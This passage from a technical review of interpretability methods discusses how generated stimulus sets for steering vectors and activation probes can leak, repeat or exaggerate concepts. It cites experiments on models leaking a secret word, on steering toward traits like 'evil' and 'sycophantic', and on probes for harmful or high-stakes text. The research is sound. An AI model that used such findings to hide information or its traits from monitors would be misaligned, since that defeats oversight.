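Researchers could ban associated words and images as well as the concept's name, but an experiment by Holtzman and West (2026) in *Can You Keep a Secret?* suggests that this would cause a different problem. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin", "patience" or "copper", and told it not to mention the word or hint at it. Then they asked for a short story on no particular subject.

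To find out whether the secret had affected the story, they showed a guesser two stories with different secrets and asked which one had a given word as its secret. The guesser was normally the same model as the writer. Chance is 50%. Each model made about 420 choices and saw every pair in both orders, because some models tend to favour the first story.

The secret word appeared in none of the stories, but five of the seven models still picked the right story more often than chance, from 64% of the time for Grok 4 to 79% for Llama 4 Maverick. In one blatant leak, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose secret word was "violin", described a slender stringed instrument, its amber wood and its bow. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself, so the effect doesn't depend on a model recognising its own habits.

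GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% and 45%, below the 50% expected from a guesser with no information. This still indicates some connection between secret and story. Holtzman and West interpret it as the same signal reversed, with the guesser consistently choosing the wrong story. But the evidence for these two models is weaker, because Gemini's result was only just significant, GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 0% for "bracket" to 100% for "entropy", and DeepSeek scored 50% on GPT-5.4's stories.

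The prohibition reduced the leak somewhat. Without an instruction to keep the word secret, four of the five models in the main experiment scored between 97% and 100%, and the instruction lowered three of those scores by 20 to 27 points. The leak was also weaker when the secrets were randomly sampled nouns such as "panel" and "processing". It disappeared in one-line jokes, where several models told much the same joke whatever the secret was. Short, tightly constrained texts may therefore leak less, but a set of near-identical jokes would make poor stimuli.

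Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme, image and word that a reader might associate with the secret. All the models except DeepSeek now scored well below chance, and GPT-5.4 fell to 9%. When told to avoid "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off at more than ninety miles an hour. The instruction had produced the opposite of patience, whereas ordinary text would have been unrelated to it.

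The experiment used single words and did not measure activations. It also differs from the emotion recipe, where the writer is supposed to convey the emotion. It is more relevant to the negative side of a contrastive set, where prompts often tell the generator or the subject model to leave the concept out. If the model overcorrects, the direction runs from the concept to an exaggerated opposite rather than to ordinary text.

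A ban can also create a difference between the two sides by removing a habit, such as a stock setting, from only one of them, so that it no longer cancels out. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, several of them with nearly identical openings, although the secrets were words like "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

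## Repetition and narrow coverage

Sonnet 4.6's repeated use of lighthouses is an extreme case of a common problem. When researchers send a generator the same request many times, the same settings, names and plots recur. A stimulus set of several hundred pairs may then contain much less information than its size suggests and may leave out whole kinds of situations in which the concept occurs.

### Why one request keeps producing the same story

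A language model writes by picking each token from a probability distribution. Separate requests with the same wording start from the same distribution, and the model has no record of its earlier answers. If a story about fear has a 30% chance of opening with the name "Sarah", then about 30% of the stories will open with Sarah, no matter how many the researchers collect. A person writing a hundred stories would remember the first few Sarahs and choose another name. Early choices also constrain later ones, so a story that opens in a lighthouse will probably go on to a storm and a keeper.

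Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this repetition with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and compared them using an embedding model, which maps texts with similar content to similar vectors. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

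Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, but eventually the text becomes incoherent. Jiang and colleagues also tried a high temperature with a sampling method meant to preserve coherence, and 61.2% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. They cite earlier studies that attribute the repetition to training on model-written text, training to fit human preferences, and too little variety in the original training data.

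Using a second generator may not add much variety, because different models often give similar answers too. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which scored 0.81, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may share data sources or train on other models' output, but they could not check this.

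The size of the effect is in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. They measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

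Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models from three companies for 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. A researcher who added another generator to this pool would mostly have collected more river metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, though, and the remaining answers included comparisons to sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles.

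These experiments used general requests, not contrastive pairs, and the prompts for a stimulus set usually include some variety. The 100 topics that Sofroniew and colleagues used would have prevented the stories from repeating one setting, such as a lighthouse, a thousand times. But a list of topics varies only the setting. The characters' behavior is still left to the generator, so a frightened person may act much the same way in a story about a fence dispute as in one about a scholarship.

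### Three measures of diversity

The simplest measure counts repeated sequences of words:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

The sentences "The phone rang at two" and "The phone rang at three" each contain four two-word sequences and share three of them, so distinct-2 is 5/8, or about 0.63. If the second sentence is "A call came around two", the score rises to 1, although the event is the same. Distinct-n therefore misses the same content repeated in different words. It also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur, so comparisons need texts of similar length.

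Average embedding similarity, which Jiang and colleagues used, can catch paraphrases:

average similarity = the mean of eᵢ · eⱼ over all pairs of different texts

Here eᵢ is the embedding of text i, scaled to length 1. As Schaeffer and colleagues showed, a high value may only mean that the texts answer the same prompt. The average also can't always distinguish a set with one dominant plot and a few odd exceptions from a set of many plots that all somewhat resemble one another.

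The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of different texts. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every two of the n texts, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on add up to 1, and the score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 for n identical texts and n for n texts with no similarity. For 100 texts, it is about 4 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8, and only about 7 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7, which is typical of different ideas in answer to one prompt. The score is useful for comparing two sets under the same embedding model, but it does not count the ideas in a set.

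The Vendi score can also rise without a matching rise in ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tested reworded prompts using effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels of the answers, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance.

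A more basic limitation for a contrastive set is that all three measures ignore which texts are positive and which are negative. Names, jobs and towns may vary a great deal while every frightened character freezes and every calm one makes tea. The varied details raise the score, but the repeated reactions are mainly what distort the direction. The measures also cannot show that a kind of situation is missing, because they compare the texts only with one another.

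### What 200 pairs are worth

Repetition slows the rate at which chance details average out. Suppose a set has n pairs, with m pairs for each scenario, and the differences between positive and negative activations have a correlation of r for any two pairs from the same scenario. The variance of their average is then 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent pairs. The set is worth as many independent pairs as

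effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a generator writes 200 pairs from 10 scenarios, m is 20. With r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 200/10.5, or about 19. Writing 2,000 pairs from the same 10 scenarios would raise it only to 19.9, and no number of pairs could bring it above 20. Spreading the original 200 pairs over 100 scenarios would raise it to about 133.

The correlation r depends only on what the subtraction leaves, such as the slippers, and not on how similar the texts are overall. Well-matched pairs may therefore have a fairly low r even if the stories look monotonous, as when two pairs are about the same phone call.

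The formula also applies when the subject model writes the responses. Karny and colleagues collected 400 responses per trait, which make 200 pairs before filtering, but these come from only five pairs of system prompts, with 40 questions each. If r were 0.3 among pairs that share the same system prompts, the 200 pairs would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones. That value of r is a guess, and a researcher would have to estimate it from the activations.

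As with imbalances, recomputing the direction from random subsets of the pairs will not reveal this problem. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that directions from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.99. When they kept the examples and changed only the prompt format, by adding an instruction or some worked examples, the similarity fell to between 0.25 and 0.86, even among formats where they read the activations at the same answer token. Every example in a set shared the format, so resampling the examples could not show how much the direction depended on it. Leaving out whole scenarios is a better test than leaving out random pairs.

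Even then, the effective sample size reflects only the noise. Using it assumes that the 10 scenarios are representative of the situations in which the concept occurs, but the first 10 scenarios a language model generates are unlikely to be representative.

### When one kind of situation covers the rest

How much this matters depends on the concept, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, a preprint by the independent researcher Checkervarty (2026). Checkervarty trained three probes: a high-stakes probe to detect situations in which a lot could go wrong, a harmful probe to detect replies that could hurt somebody, and an instruction probe to detect whether a reply does what the user requested.

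Four generators (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B) wrote the training conversations, and the main subject model was Gemma-3-27B-IT. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 evaluation sets, with four for high-stakes conversations, four for harmful replies and six for instruction-following. Each set contains a different kind of conversation. The high-stakes sets, for example, consist of chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, dialogues between doctors and patients, and records of a model using software tools.

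Each generator received two prompts. The general prompt contained a definition of the concept and one example, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 generated samples, with eight random draws at each size.

With detailed prompts, 80 samples were nearly enough for the high-stakes and harmful probes, but the instruction probes needed several hundred. To find out why, Checkervarty sorted the generated samples by kind and trained probes on one kind alone, on the full mixture, and on the mixture without one kind. The table gives medians, except in the first row. "Samples for half the gain" is the number of samples at which a probe reaches half of its eventual improvement in AUROC.

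| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC lost with 80 samples instead of 590 (range over generators) | 0.007–0.024 | 0.013–0.055 | 0.076–0.208 |
| Samples for half the gain, all of the kind tested | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Samples for half the gain, full mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the kind tested | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC of a probe from one kind on the other kinds, generated text | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
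| The same, text from existing datasets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

For each of the three concepts, a probe needs about equally few samples to learn a single kind of conversation. The concepts differ in how much the probe learns about one kind from examples of the others. A high-stakes doctor's note and a high-stakes chatbot request presumably have the danger in common, so a probe trained on one also learns about the other. Failures to follow instructions have less in common. They include refusing a harmless request, repeating an earlier answer when the user has supplied a new document, and contradicting the document. A probe that trains on refusals can do well just by recognising refusals. With text from existing datasets, such a probe was close to chance on every other kind of failure.

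Breadth therefore pays when the examples of a concept have little in common beyond the label, and it adds little when one kind already teaches the rest. Checkervarty turns this into a rough rule for budgeting. If a concept has K kinds and a probe from one kind scores an AUROC of T on the others, the mixture needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many samples as a set of the right kind alone. R is 1 if every kind fully covers the others and K if a probe from one kind is merely guessing on the rest. On text from existing datasets, the rule gives 5.1 for instruction-following, close to the measured 4.7. On generated text it gives only 3.0, while the measured value is 6.3. Transfer looks better on generated text than it is, perhaps because all of one generator's samples share habits that help to separate the two sides.

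More samples do not make up for a prompt that leaves out relevant kinds of examples. With the general prompt, the instruction probes reached an average AUROC of only 0.71 with 590 samples. With Llama as the generator, the score fell from 0.778 with 80 samples to 0.712 with 590, which may mean that the probe was learning more of the patterns specific to Llama's text. Combining several generators helped for high-stakes situations, made no difference for harmful replies and made the instruction probes worse. Adding a second generator therefore does not remove the need to list the missing situations.

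The ordering of the three concepts is fairly well supported, since it also appeared with three smaller subject models and with text from existing datasets. But three concepts are a small basis for a general rule, and many individual estimates are very uncertain. Checkervarty also decided when to stop training by testing on conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets, so even the general-prompt results depended partly on data from the test domain, which a researcher with only generated text would not have.

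A direction computed from one kind can detect the others well even if the kinds yield different directions. Checkervarty computed a difference of means for each kind and found that these directions were nearly at right angles to one another for all three concepts. For high-stakes situations, the directions still classified the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95. A slight overlap between two directions is enough for this if the activations vary little along them. Steering adds the whole direction, including the part that belongs to only one kind, so narrow coverage could do more harm in steering than in detection, though the study did not test this.

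### Diversity and the quality of a detector

Researchers can also test whether diversity matters by steering a model to write the positive examples. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two versions of OLMo-2 towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source document. Stronger steering generally made the fault more obvious, but the responses became less coherent and more alike. They measured similarity by compressing the whole set of responses, since repeated phrases make a file shrink more. Diversity fell as steering got stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault.

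They then trained detectors on these responses by substituting them for the faulty examples in an existing training set. For comparison, they also trained detectors on examples obtained by prompting. Steered data gave the better detector in only 41 of 136 configurations. The best steered set beat prompting for three of the four faults, although for hallucination only by 0.991 to 0.989.

To predict which sets would make good detectors, Deshpande and colleagues first combined a judge's rating of how clearly the fault appeared with a rating of coherence. The correlation between this score and the detector's AUROC ranged from −0.05 to 0.38 across the four faults. Adding a measure similar to distinct-n raised the range to 0.27 to 0.43, so they recommend including diversity in the score.

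This is weak evidence for an effect of diversity itself. Each correlation is based on 28 detectors, and only two of the four in the second range were statistically significant. Coherence alone correlated more strongly, at 0.60 to 0.88 for three faults but −0.69 for sycophancy. Steering strength also changed fault, coherence and diversity together. A cleaner test would vary only the number of scenarios. The detectors were also fine-tuned language models, which might respond to repetition differently than a difference of means would.

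### Pairs that agree too well

Repetition may also distort directional agreement, a useful check on the direction itself. To calculate it, subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each pair, then average the cosines between these differences and the overall direction. Braun and colleagues measured directional agreement on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. On datasets with higher agreement, steering had a larger effect and backfired on fewer questions. It backfired on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% in individual datasets.

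In his later study, Braun interprets low agreement as a sign that different pairs produce different directions for the same behaviour, so no single direction approximates it well. This interpretation is sensible, and it might encourage researchers to generate sets with high agreement. However, a repetitive generator could produce such sets without giving a cleaner concept direction.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, since neither study varied the amount of repetition. Suppose each pair's difference consists of the concept's shift, with length 1, and incidental content at right angles to it, with length 2. In a large and varied set, the incidental content averages out, so the direction matches the concept. Each pair's agreement with that direction is still only 1/√5, or about 0.45, because the pair's own incidental content is twice as long as the concept's shift.

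Now suppose that the generator repeats half of the incidental content (by squared length) in every pair. For example, the frightened character always holds their breath and the calm one always finds their slippers. This shared half stays in the direction, whose length rises to √3. Agreement increases to √3/√5, or 0.77, while the direction's cosine with the concept falls from 1 to 1/√3, or 0.58.

Comparing differences only between pairs from different scenarios would remove some of the false agreement, but not the part caused by a reaction that the generator uses in every scenario.

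## Exaggerated and stereotyped examples

When a generator uses the same reaction in every scenario, the reaction is often obvious, like the slack jaws in the stories about surprise. Such examples are caricatures, which show the concept more strongly or more stereotypically than ordinary text does. They make the two sides of a stimulus set easy to tell apart, so the direction does very well on generated test texts, but it may do much worse on milder cases.

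### Caricature in simulated people

The idea of caricature comes from research in which a language model answers surveys or posts comments as a member of some group. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define a caricature as text that individuates, meaning that it differs recognizably from what an unspecified person would write, and that exaggerates the group's defining features at the expense of the topic. When they asked GPT-4 for a nonbinary person's comments on computers and electronics, the comments were mostly about identity, while those it wrote as a "person" were about electronics.

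To measure exaggeration, they compared texts from three prompts: one that names a persona and a topic, one that names only the topic, and one that names only the persona. They took the words that best distinguish the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts and used the embeddings of those words to build an axis from topic to persona. If a is the average cosine similarity between a prompt's texts and this axis, then

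exaggeration = (a(persona and topic) − a(topic only)) / (a(persona only) − a(topic only))

A score of 0 means that naming the persona made no difference along the axis, and a score of 1 means that naming the topic made no difference.

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas on 30 topics, each in a general and a specific version, with 100 texts per combination. General, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most exaggeration. Exaggeration fell as they made the health topic more specific. In simulated forum comments, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas.

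A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, but one simulated woman with no topic to discuss praised her new vacuum cleaner.

These figures describe GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models may behave differently. Later work suggests that extra detail helps if it is realistic. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that simulated personality scores came closer to human ones as persona profiles became more detailed and realistic, while rewording the prompt changed little. But details invented by a model can introduce bias. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), profiles became more positive and subjective as the model wrote more of their content, often using words such as "proud" and "community". Both results concern personality and sentiment, so they are only indirect evidence about exaggeration.

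### How a stimulus set becomes extreme

Three steps in the usual recipes push examples towards the extreme. The first is a request that names a trait and little else, much like the persona-only prompt that defines a score of 1 in Cheng and colleagues' formula. In the Persona Vectors recipe, the resulting system prompts tell the subject model to show a trait, often with no setting and no indication of how strongly. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) lists an instruction for "evil" that calls for responses "focusing on harming people and causing suffering", which excludes milder behaviour such as slight dishonesty to get a refund. The instruction it lists for "impolite" is less extreme and only tells the model to be blunt without concern for courtesy.

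The emotion recipe is better in this respect because it also specifies each story's topic. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using stories written by Claude Opus 4.5, five for each combination of 23 emotions and 25 topics. If Cheng and colleagues' finding applies here, the topics should reduce exaggeration somewhat. But a topic only determines what the story is about, so the generator can still make every character terrified.

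The recipes also contrast a trait with its opposite rather than its absence. Lu and colleagues ask for a negative instruction that tells the model to avoid the trait "and instead exhibit the opposing behavior". Wu and Henriksson pair "evil" with "good" and "apathetic" with "empathetic". Karny and colleagues' empathy prompts contrast compassion with dismissive detachment. Most ordinary replies are neither compassionate nor dismissive, so they don't resemble either side of such a set.

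Finally, a judge removes weak examples. Wu and Henriksson kept a response only if GPT-4.1-mini gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Karny and colleagues used a cut-off of 50 for both sides, so a mildly empathetic response that scores 40 is discarded if it came from a positive prompt but kept as an example of no empathy if it came from a negative one. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten pairs differed by 50 points or more. They started with 240 traits and report 240 trait directions, so this rule removed few traits, if any.

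It's unclear how much of the exaggeration comes from the judge. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) elicited "evil" responses from a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned to be amoral. The responses to positive prompts averaged 55.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 41. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of 29, so these scores must cluster towards the two ends. When scores cluster this way, the judge has few mild examples to remove, and most of the exaggeration comes from the instructions and the subject model.

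A judge can also sort examples by strength instead of discarding the weak ones. When Lu and colleagues studied roles such as "robot", their judge separated responses that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. They then computed separate vectors for the two groups.

### What a threshold between extremes misses

Suppose that a direction for rudeness gives neutral emails an average score of 0, curt replies 3 and insults 10. Within each group, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. A researcher places the detection threshold midway between the averages of the two sides of the stimulus set. With these invented numbers, the results depend heavily on which texts the set contains:

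| Stimulus set | Threshold | Accuracy on generated test set | Curt replies caught | Neutral emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and neutral emails | 5 | 99.96% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Insults and gushing politeness (average −10) | 0 | almost 100% | 98% | 50% |
| Curt replies and neutral emails | 1.5 | 84% | 84% | 16% |

When the set contrasts insults with neutral emails, the detector looks nearly perfect but misses 91% of the curt replies. Replacing the neutral emails with gushingly polite ones lowers the threshold, so the detector happens to catch the curt replies, but it also flags half of all neutral emails. The set with the worst test result produces the most useful detector for everyday rudeness.

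All three rows use the same direction, which ranks a random curt reply above a random neutral email 92% of the time. The exaggerated examples put the threshold in the wrong place but left the ranking intact, so a researcher with some mild examples could fix the detector by moving the threshold.

A similar problem may affect the scale in a user study by Karny and colleagues. They set the top of each trait's scale using prompts that Haiku wrote to express the trait "at the highest degree possible". Eighty participants then wrote system prompts for a supportive chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. For empathy, the predictions correlated with the scores from the activations at 0.68 but were higher on average. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that users misjudge their chatbots. The gap may instead arise because an ordinary request for empathy scores low on a scale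 whose top comes from deliberately extreme prompts. This would not explain why participants underestimated other traits, such as seriousness.

### The most steerable traits in two open models

If the recipe captures extremes better than moderate behaviour, exaggerated traits should be the easiest to steer. Zeng and colleagues found roughly this when they audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits came from therapy, general style, primary-school teaching and the work of AI agents. For each trait, they steered with a difference of means at several strengths and had gpt-oss-20b score the responses from 0 to 100. The gain is the score at the highest strength minus the score without steering, averaged over several layers.

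"Hyperbolic" gained the most in both models, rising 42.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 45.5 in gpt-oss-20b. The next largest gains in Qwen3-8B were for "impolite" (40.8), rigid adherence to protocol (39.3) and "hallucinating" (38.6). In gpt-oss-20b, they were for "creative/playful" (39.8), excessive validation (35.0) and "sycophantic" (32.7). Polite and steady traits showed little change or fell. For example, "respectful" fell by 1.6 points in Qwen3-8B and 4.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

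A rival explanation is that chat models are already respectful, so the score has no room to rise. Zeng and colleagues called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A simple screen that relies almost entirely on the unsteered score predicted their labels for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this agreement is automatic because the labels are defined partly by the unsteered score, so it supports the ceiling explanation less strongly than it seems to.

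It is fairer to compare each gain as a share of the points left below the maximum of 100. In gpt-oss-20b, "optimistic" started at 76.0 and gained 10.3 points, or 43% of the 24 available. "Hyperbolic" gained 45.5 points, which is at least 45.5% of the points available to it, and more if it started well above zero. At least for this pair, the ceiling could explain much of the difference in raw points.

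Wu and Henriksson's results also suggest that steering towards the pleasant end of a direction can have a large effect when the measured score isn't already near its limit. They had gpt-oss-20b grade student answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and steered it away from "evil", towards "good". The average grade rose by 0.233, from 0.525. However, steering towards "hallucinating" also raised grades, by 0.142, so some of the leniency may come from steering disrupting the model's judgment.

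But a ceiling can't explain a large fall, such as the 27.4 points "humorous" lost in gpt-oss-20b when Zeng and colleagues steered towards it. Strong steering may have damaged the responses, which would lower high scores more than low ones. Steering away from polite traits would be a better test, because their scores have plenty of room to fall, but the audit did not do this systematically.

The audit also did not test random directions of the same length for comparison. This matters especially for "hyperbolic" because Lu and colleagues found that pushing models far from their default assistant character often produces a mystical, theatrical style. A strong push in a direction that has little to do with hyperbole might therefore also raise the hyperbole score. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b judged its own responses.

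The ceiling probably accounts for much of the gap between polite and exaggerated traits. Zeng and colleagues did not vary how extreme the examples were, so their results can't show whether caricatured stimulus sets contribute to the gap.

### Ordering mild cases with strong examples

Strong examples are statistically useful because they produce a larger concept shift without necessarily adding noise. In the rudeness example, insults shift the score by 10 and curt replies by 3. If both groups are equally noisy, a researcher would need about 11 times as many curt replies as insults to estimate the direction with the same precision ((10/3)² ≈ 11).

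This assumes that insults and curt replies shift the activations in the same direction and differ only in the size of the shift. If insults also contain swearing and curt replies do not, the swearing enters the direction, as any other imbalance would. Suppose it adds a shift of 10 at right angles to the shift for rudeness. The direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with rudeness, and the average score of a curt reply drops from 3 to 2.1. With the same noise as before, the AUROC for curt replies against neutral emails falls from 0.92 to 0.84. Moving the threshold cannot repair this loss, because the ranking is worse.

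Karny and colleagues tested their directions on graded examples. For each of eight traits, they asked Haiku to write five system prompts expressing the trait at each level from 1 to 5. They scored each prompt by projecting the activation at its final token onto the trait's direction, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line's R², the share of the variation in scores that the level accounts for, was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination.

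The high R² values show that the directions respond to more and less of a trait. They are weaker evidence about mild cases, because a direction can fit well overall even if it can't tell neighbouring levels apart. If levels 1 and 2 both scored 0, level 3 scored 0.5, and levels 4 and 5 both scored 1, the R² would still be 0.90. A direction that gave levels 1 to 3 one score and levels 4 and 5 another would reach 0.75. Comparing only levels 1 and 2 would test more directly whether a direction detects a slight increase in the trait.

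Haiku also wrote the prompts used to derive the directions, so the test and the directions both reflect how it portrays each trait, including mild versions. Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the highest average R² on the graded test prompts, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. They also measured activations on instructions to show a trait. A direction that orders these instructions correctly may not correctly order replies that show the trait to different degrees.

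## What changes when another model writes the set

Researchers can test how much a direction depends on the model that wrote its stimulus set by having another model write the set and recomputing the direction. If Claude Haiku's idea of empathy shaped the first direction, another model's set should give a somewhat different one. Two studies from 2026 tried this and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In the first, a property of emotion directions was clearly visible with stories written by one model and barely visible with stories written by another. In the second, prompts written by each of four models produced directions that steered well.

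### What a swap can show

The test keeps the concept, the recipe and the subject model fixed, so any difference beyond chance must come from the generator. The recipe has to stay fixed because it can change the direction by itself. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, warns that emotion directions can shift when the subject model plays a role or writes in the first person instead of reading passages. If one generator's stories were compared with another generator's system prompts, a difference could therefore come from either the generator or the recipe.

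The most direct comparison is the cosine between the two directions. It needs a baseline, because two sets by the same generator also give different directions, as Scherbakov and colleagues found with small batches. For generators A and B, a rough correction is

corrected cosine = r_AB / √(r_AA · r_BB)

Here r_AB is the cosine between a direction from A's texts and one from B's. One of the other two terms is the cosine between directions from two separate batches of A's texts, and the other is the same for B. If r_AB is 0.36 and the other two are both 0.45, the corrected cosine is 0.8, so most of the apparent disagreement is due to chance.

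Disagreement that remains after this correction is more informative than agreement. Suppose the concept has a single true direction and the two computed directions have a cosine of 0.5 (60 degrees apart). At least one of them must be 30 degrees or more from the true direction, so its cosine with the true direction is at most 0.87. Perfect agreement sets no such limit, because both directions could have the same error.

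Researchers can also test each direction on the other generator's texts. If A's direction has an AUROC of 0.98 on new texts by A and 0.85 on texts by B, the direction may rely on A's style, or B's texts may be less clear. Researchers can check this by testing B's own direction on new texts by B. If it also scores 0.85, the drop is not evidence that A's direction relies on A's style.

Steering is a less sensitive way to compare directions because quite different directions can produce the same behaviour. In Apertus-8B, an open model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona directions from different elicitation strategies had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet all steered the model. Their earliest directions from OLMo-3's pretraining had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones and still steered the finished model.

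When a set covers many concepts, researchers can compare the geometry of the directions, or how they lie relative to one another. For example, they can check whether "afraid" is closer to "nervous" than to "proud". This works even between subject models whose activation spaces share no axes. But the geometry would stay the same if a new generator rotated all the directions together.

### Two generators and two subject models

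In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) compared geometry. They gave Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B almost the same prompt that Sofroniew and colleagues used, including the ban on emotion words. Each model wrote 1,539 stories, nine for each of the same 171 emotions. Both models then read both sets, which gives four combinations of generator and subject model.

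For each combination and layer, van der Ben and colleagues computed one vector per emotion, closely following Anthropic's recipe. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular axis along which they differ next most.

In psychology, the two main differences between emotions are often valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is). Fury and ecstasy are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while serenity is pleasant and low in arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues took human ratings of emotion words on both scales from a published lexicon. They correlated the emotions' positions on the first axis with their valence ratings, and their positions on the second axis with their arousal ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship. The ratings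 did not influence the choice of axes.

These are the highest correlations they report across the layers:

| Subject model | Generator of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Two of the arousal peaks are slightly higher in their layer-by-layer results (0.21 for Apertus and 0.43 for Gemma, each on its own stories), but the pattern is the same. For comparison, Sofroniew and colleagues reported 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

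Valence was detectable whichever model wrote the stories, but the results for arousal depended heavily on the model. With Apertus's stories, the arousal correlations were barely distinguishable from chance, especially since each was the best result from 31 or 40 layers.

The arousal correlation seems to depend on which model wrote the stories rather than on whether a model reads its own. Averaged over the two subject models, the correlation was 0.43 with Gemma's stories and 0.19 with Apertus's, and the highest value came from Apertus reading Gemma's stories. The combinations in which a model read its own stories averaged 0.29, slightly less than the 0.33 for the other two. For valence, it made no difference on average whether a model read its own stories. These results weaken the case for having the subject model write its own set, at least by this measure.

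It is unclear what Gemma's stories have that Apertus's lack. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma varies the intensity of its stories more and describes more physical signs of arousal, but they did not analyse the texts. Length may also matter. Apertus's stories averaged about 215 words and ranged from 65 to 665, while Gemma's averaged about 144 and ranged from 81 to 298. Apertus's more uneven lengths may have produced noisier averages.

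The valence results also agree less at some layers than at the peaks. At layer 12 of Gemma, the valence correlation was 0.77 with Gemma's stories and 0.06 with Apertus's. At layer 20 of Apertus, it was 0.62 with Apertus's stories and 0.20 with Gemma's. A researcher who chose one of those layers in advance would have concluded that valence depends on the generator too.

The study's main weakness is the small size of its sets. With only nine stories per emotion, the direction for any single emotion is noisy. The leading axes are less noisy because they depend on all 1,539 stories, but noise could still hide a fairly weak pattern such as arousal. Nine stories also can't cover the 100 topics in the design, so topics don't cancel across emotions as they did in Anthropic's much larger set. Each generator wrote only one set, so a consistent tendency in Apertus's writing can't be distinguished from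 chance variation. A second set from each model would have tested this.

Van der Ben and colleagues did not report the cosine between the two directions for the same emotion, so it is unknown how much the direction for "afraid" or "proud" changed. They did not steer with the directions, and they acknowledge that stimuli not written by any model would be a stronger control.

### Four generators and one benchmark

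Feng and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about their ten personality directions. They kept Llama-3-8B as the subject model and changed the model that wrote the contrasting system prompts. They then steered Llama with each set of directions and scored it on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions for each of five personality dimensions. The score for a dimension adds the results for its two opposite poles, such as outgoing and solitary.

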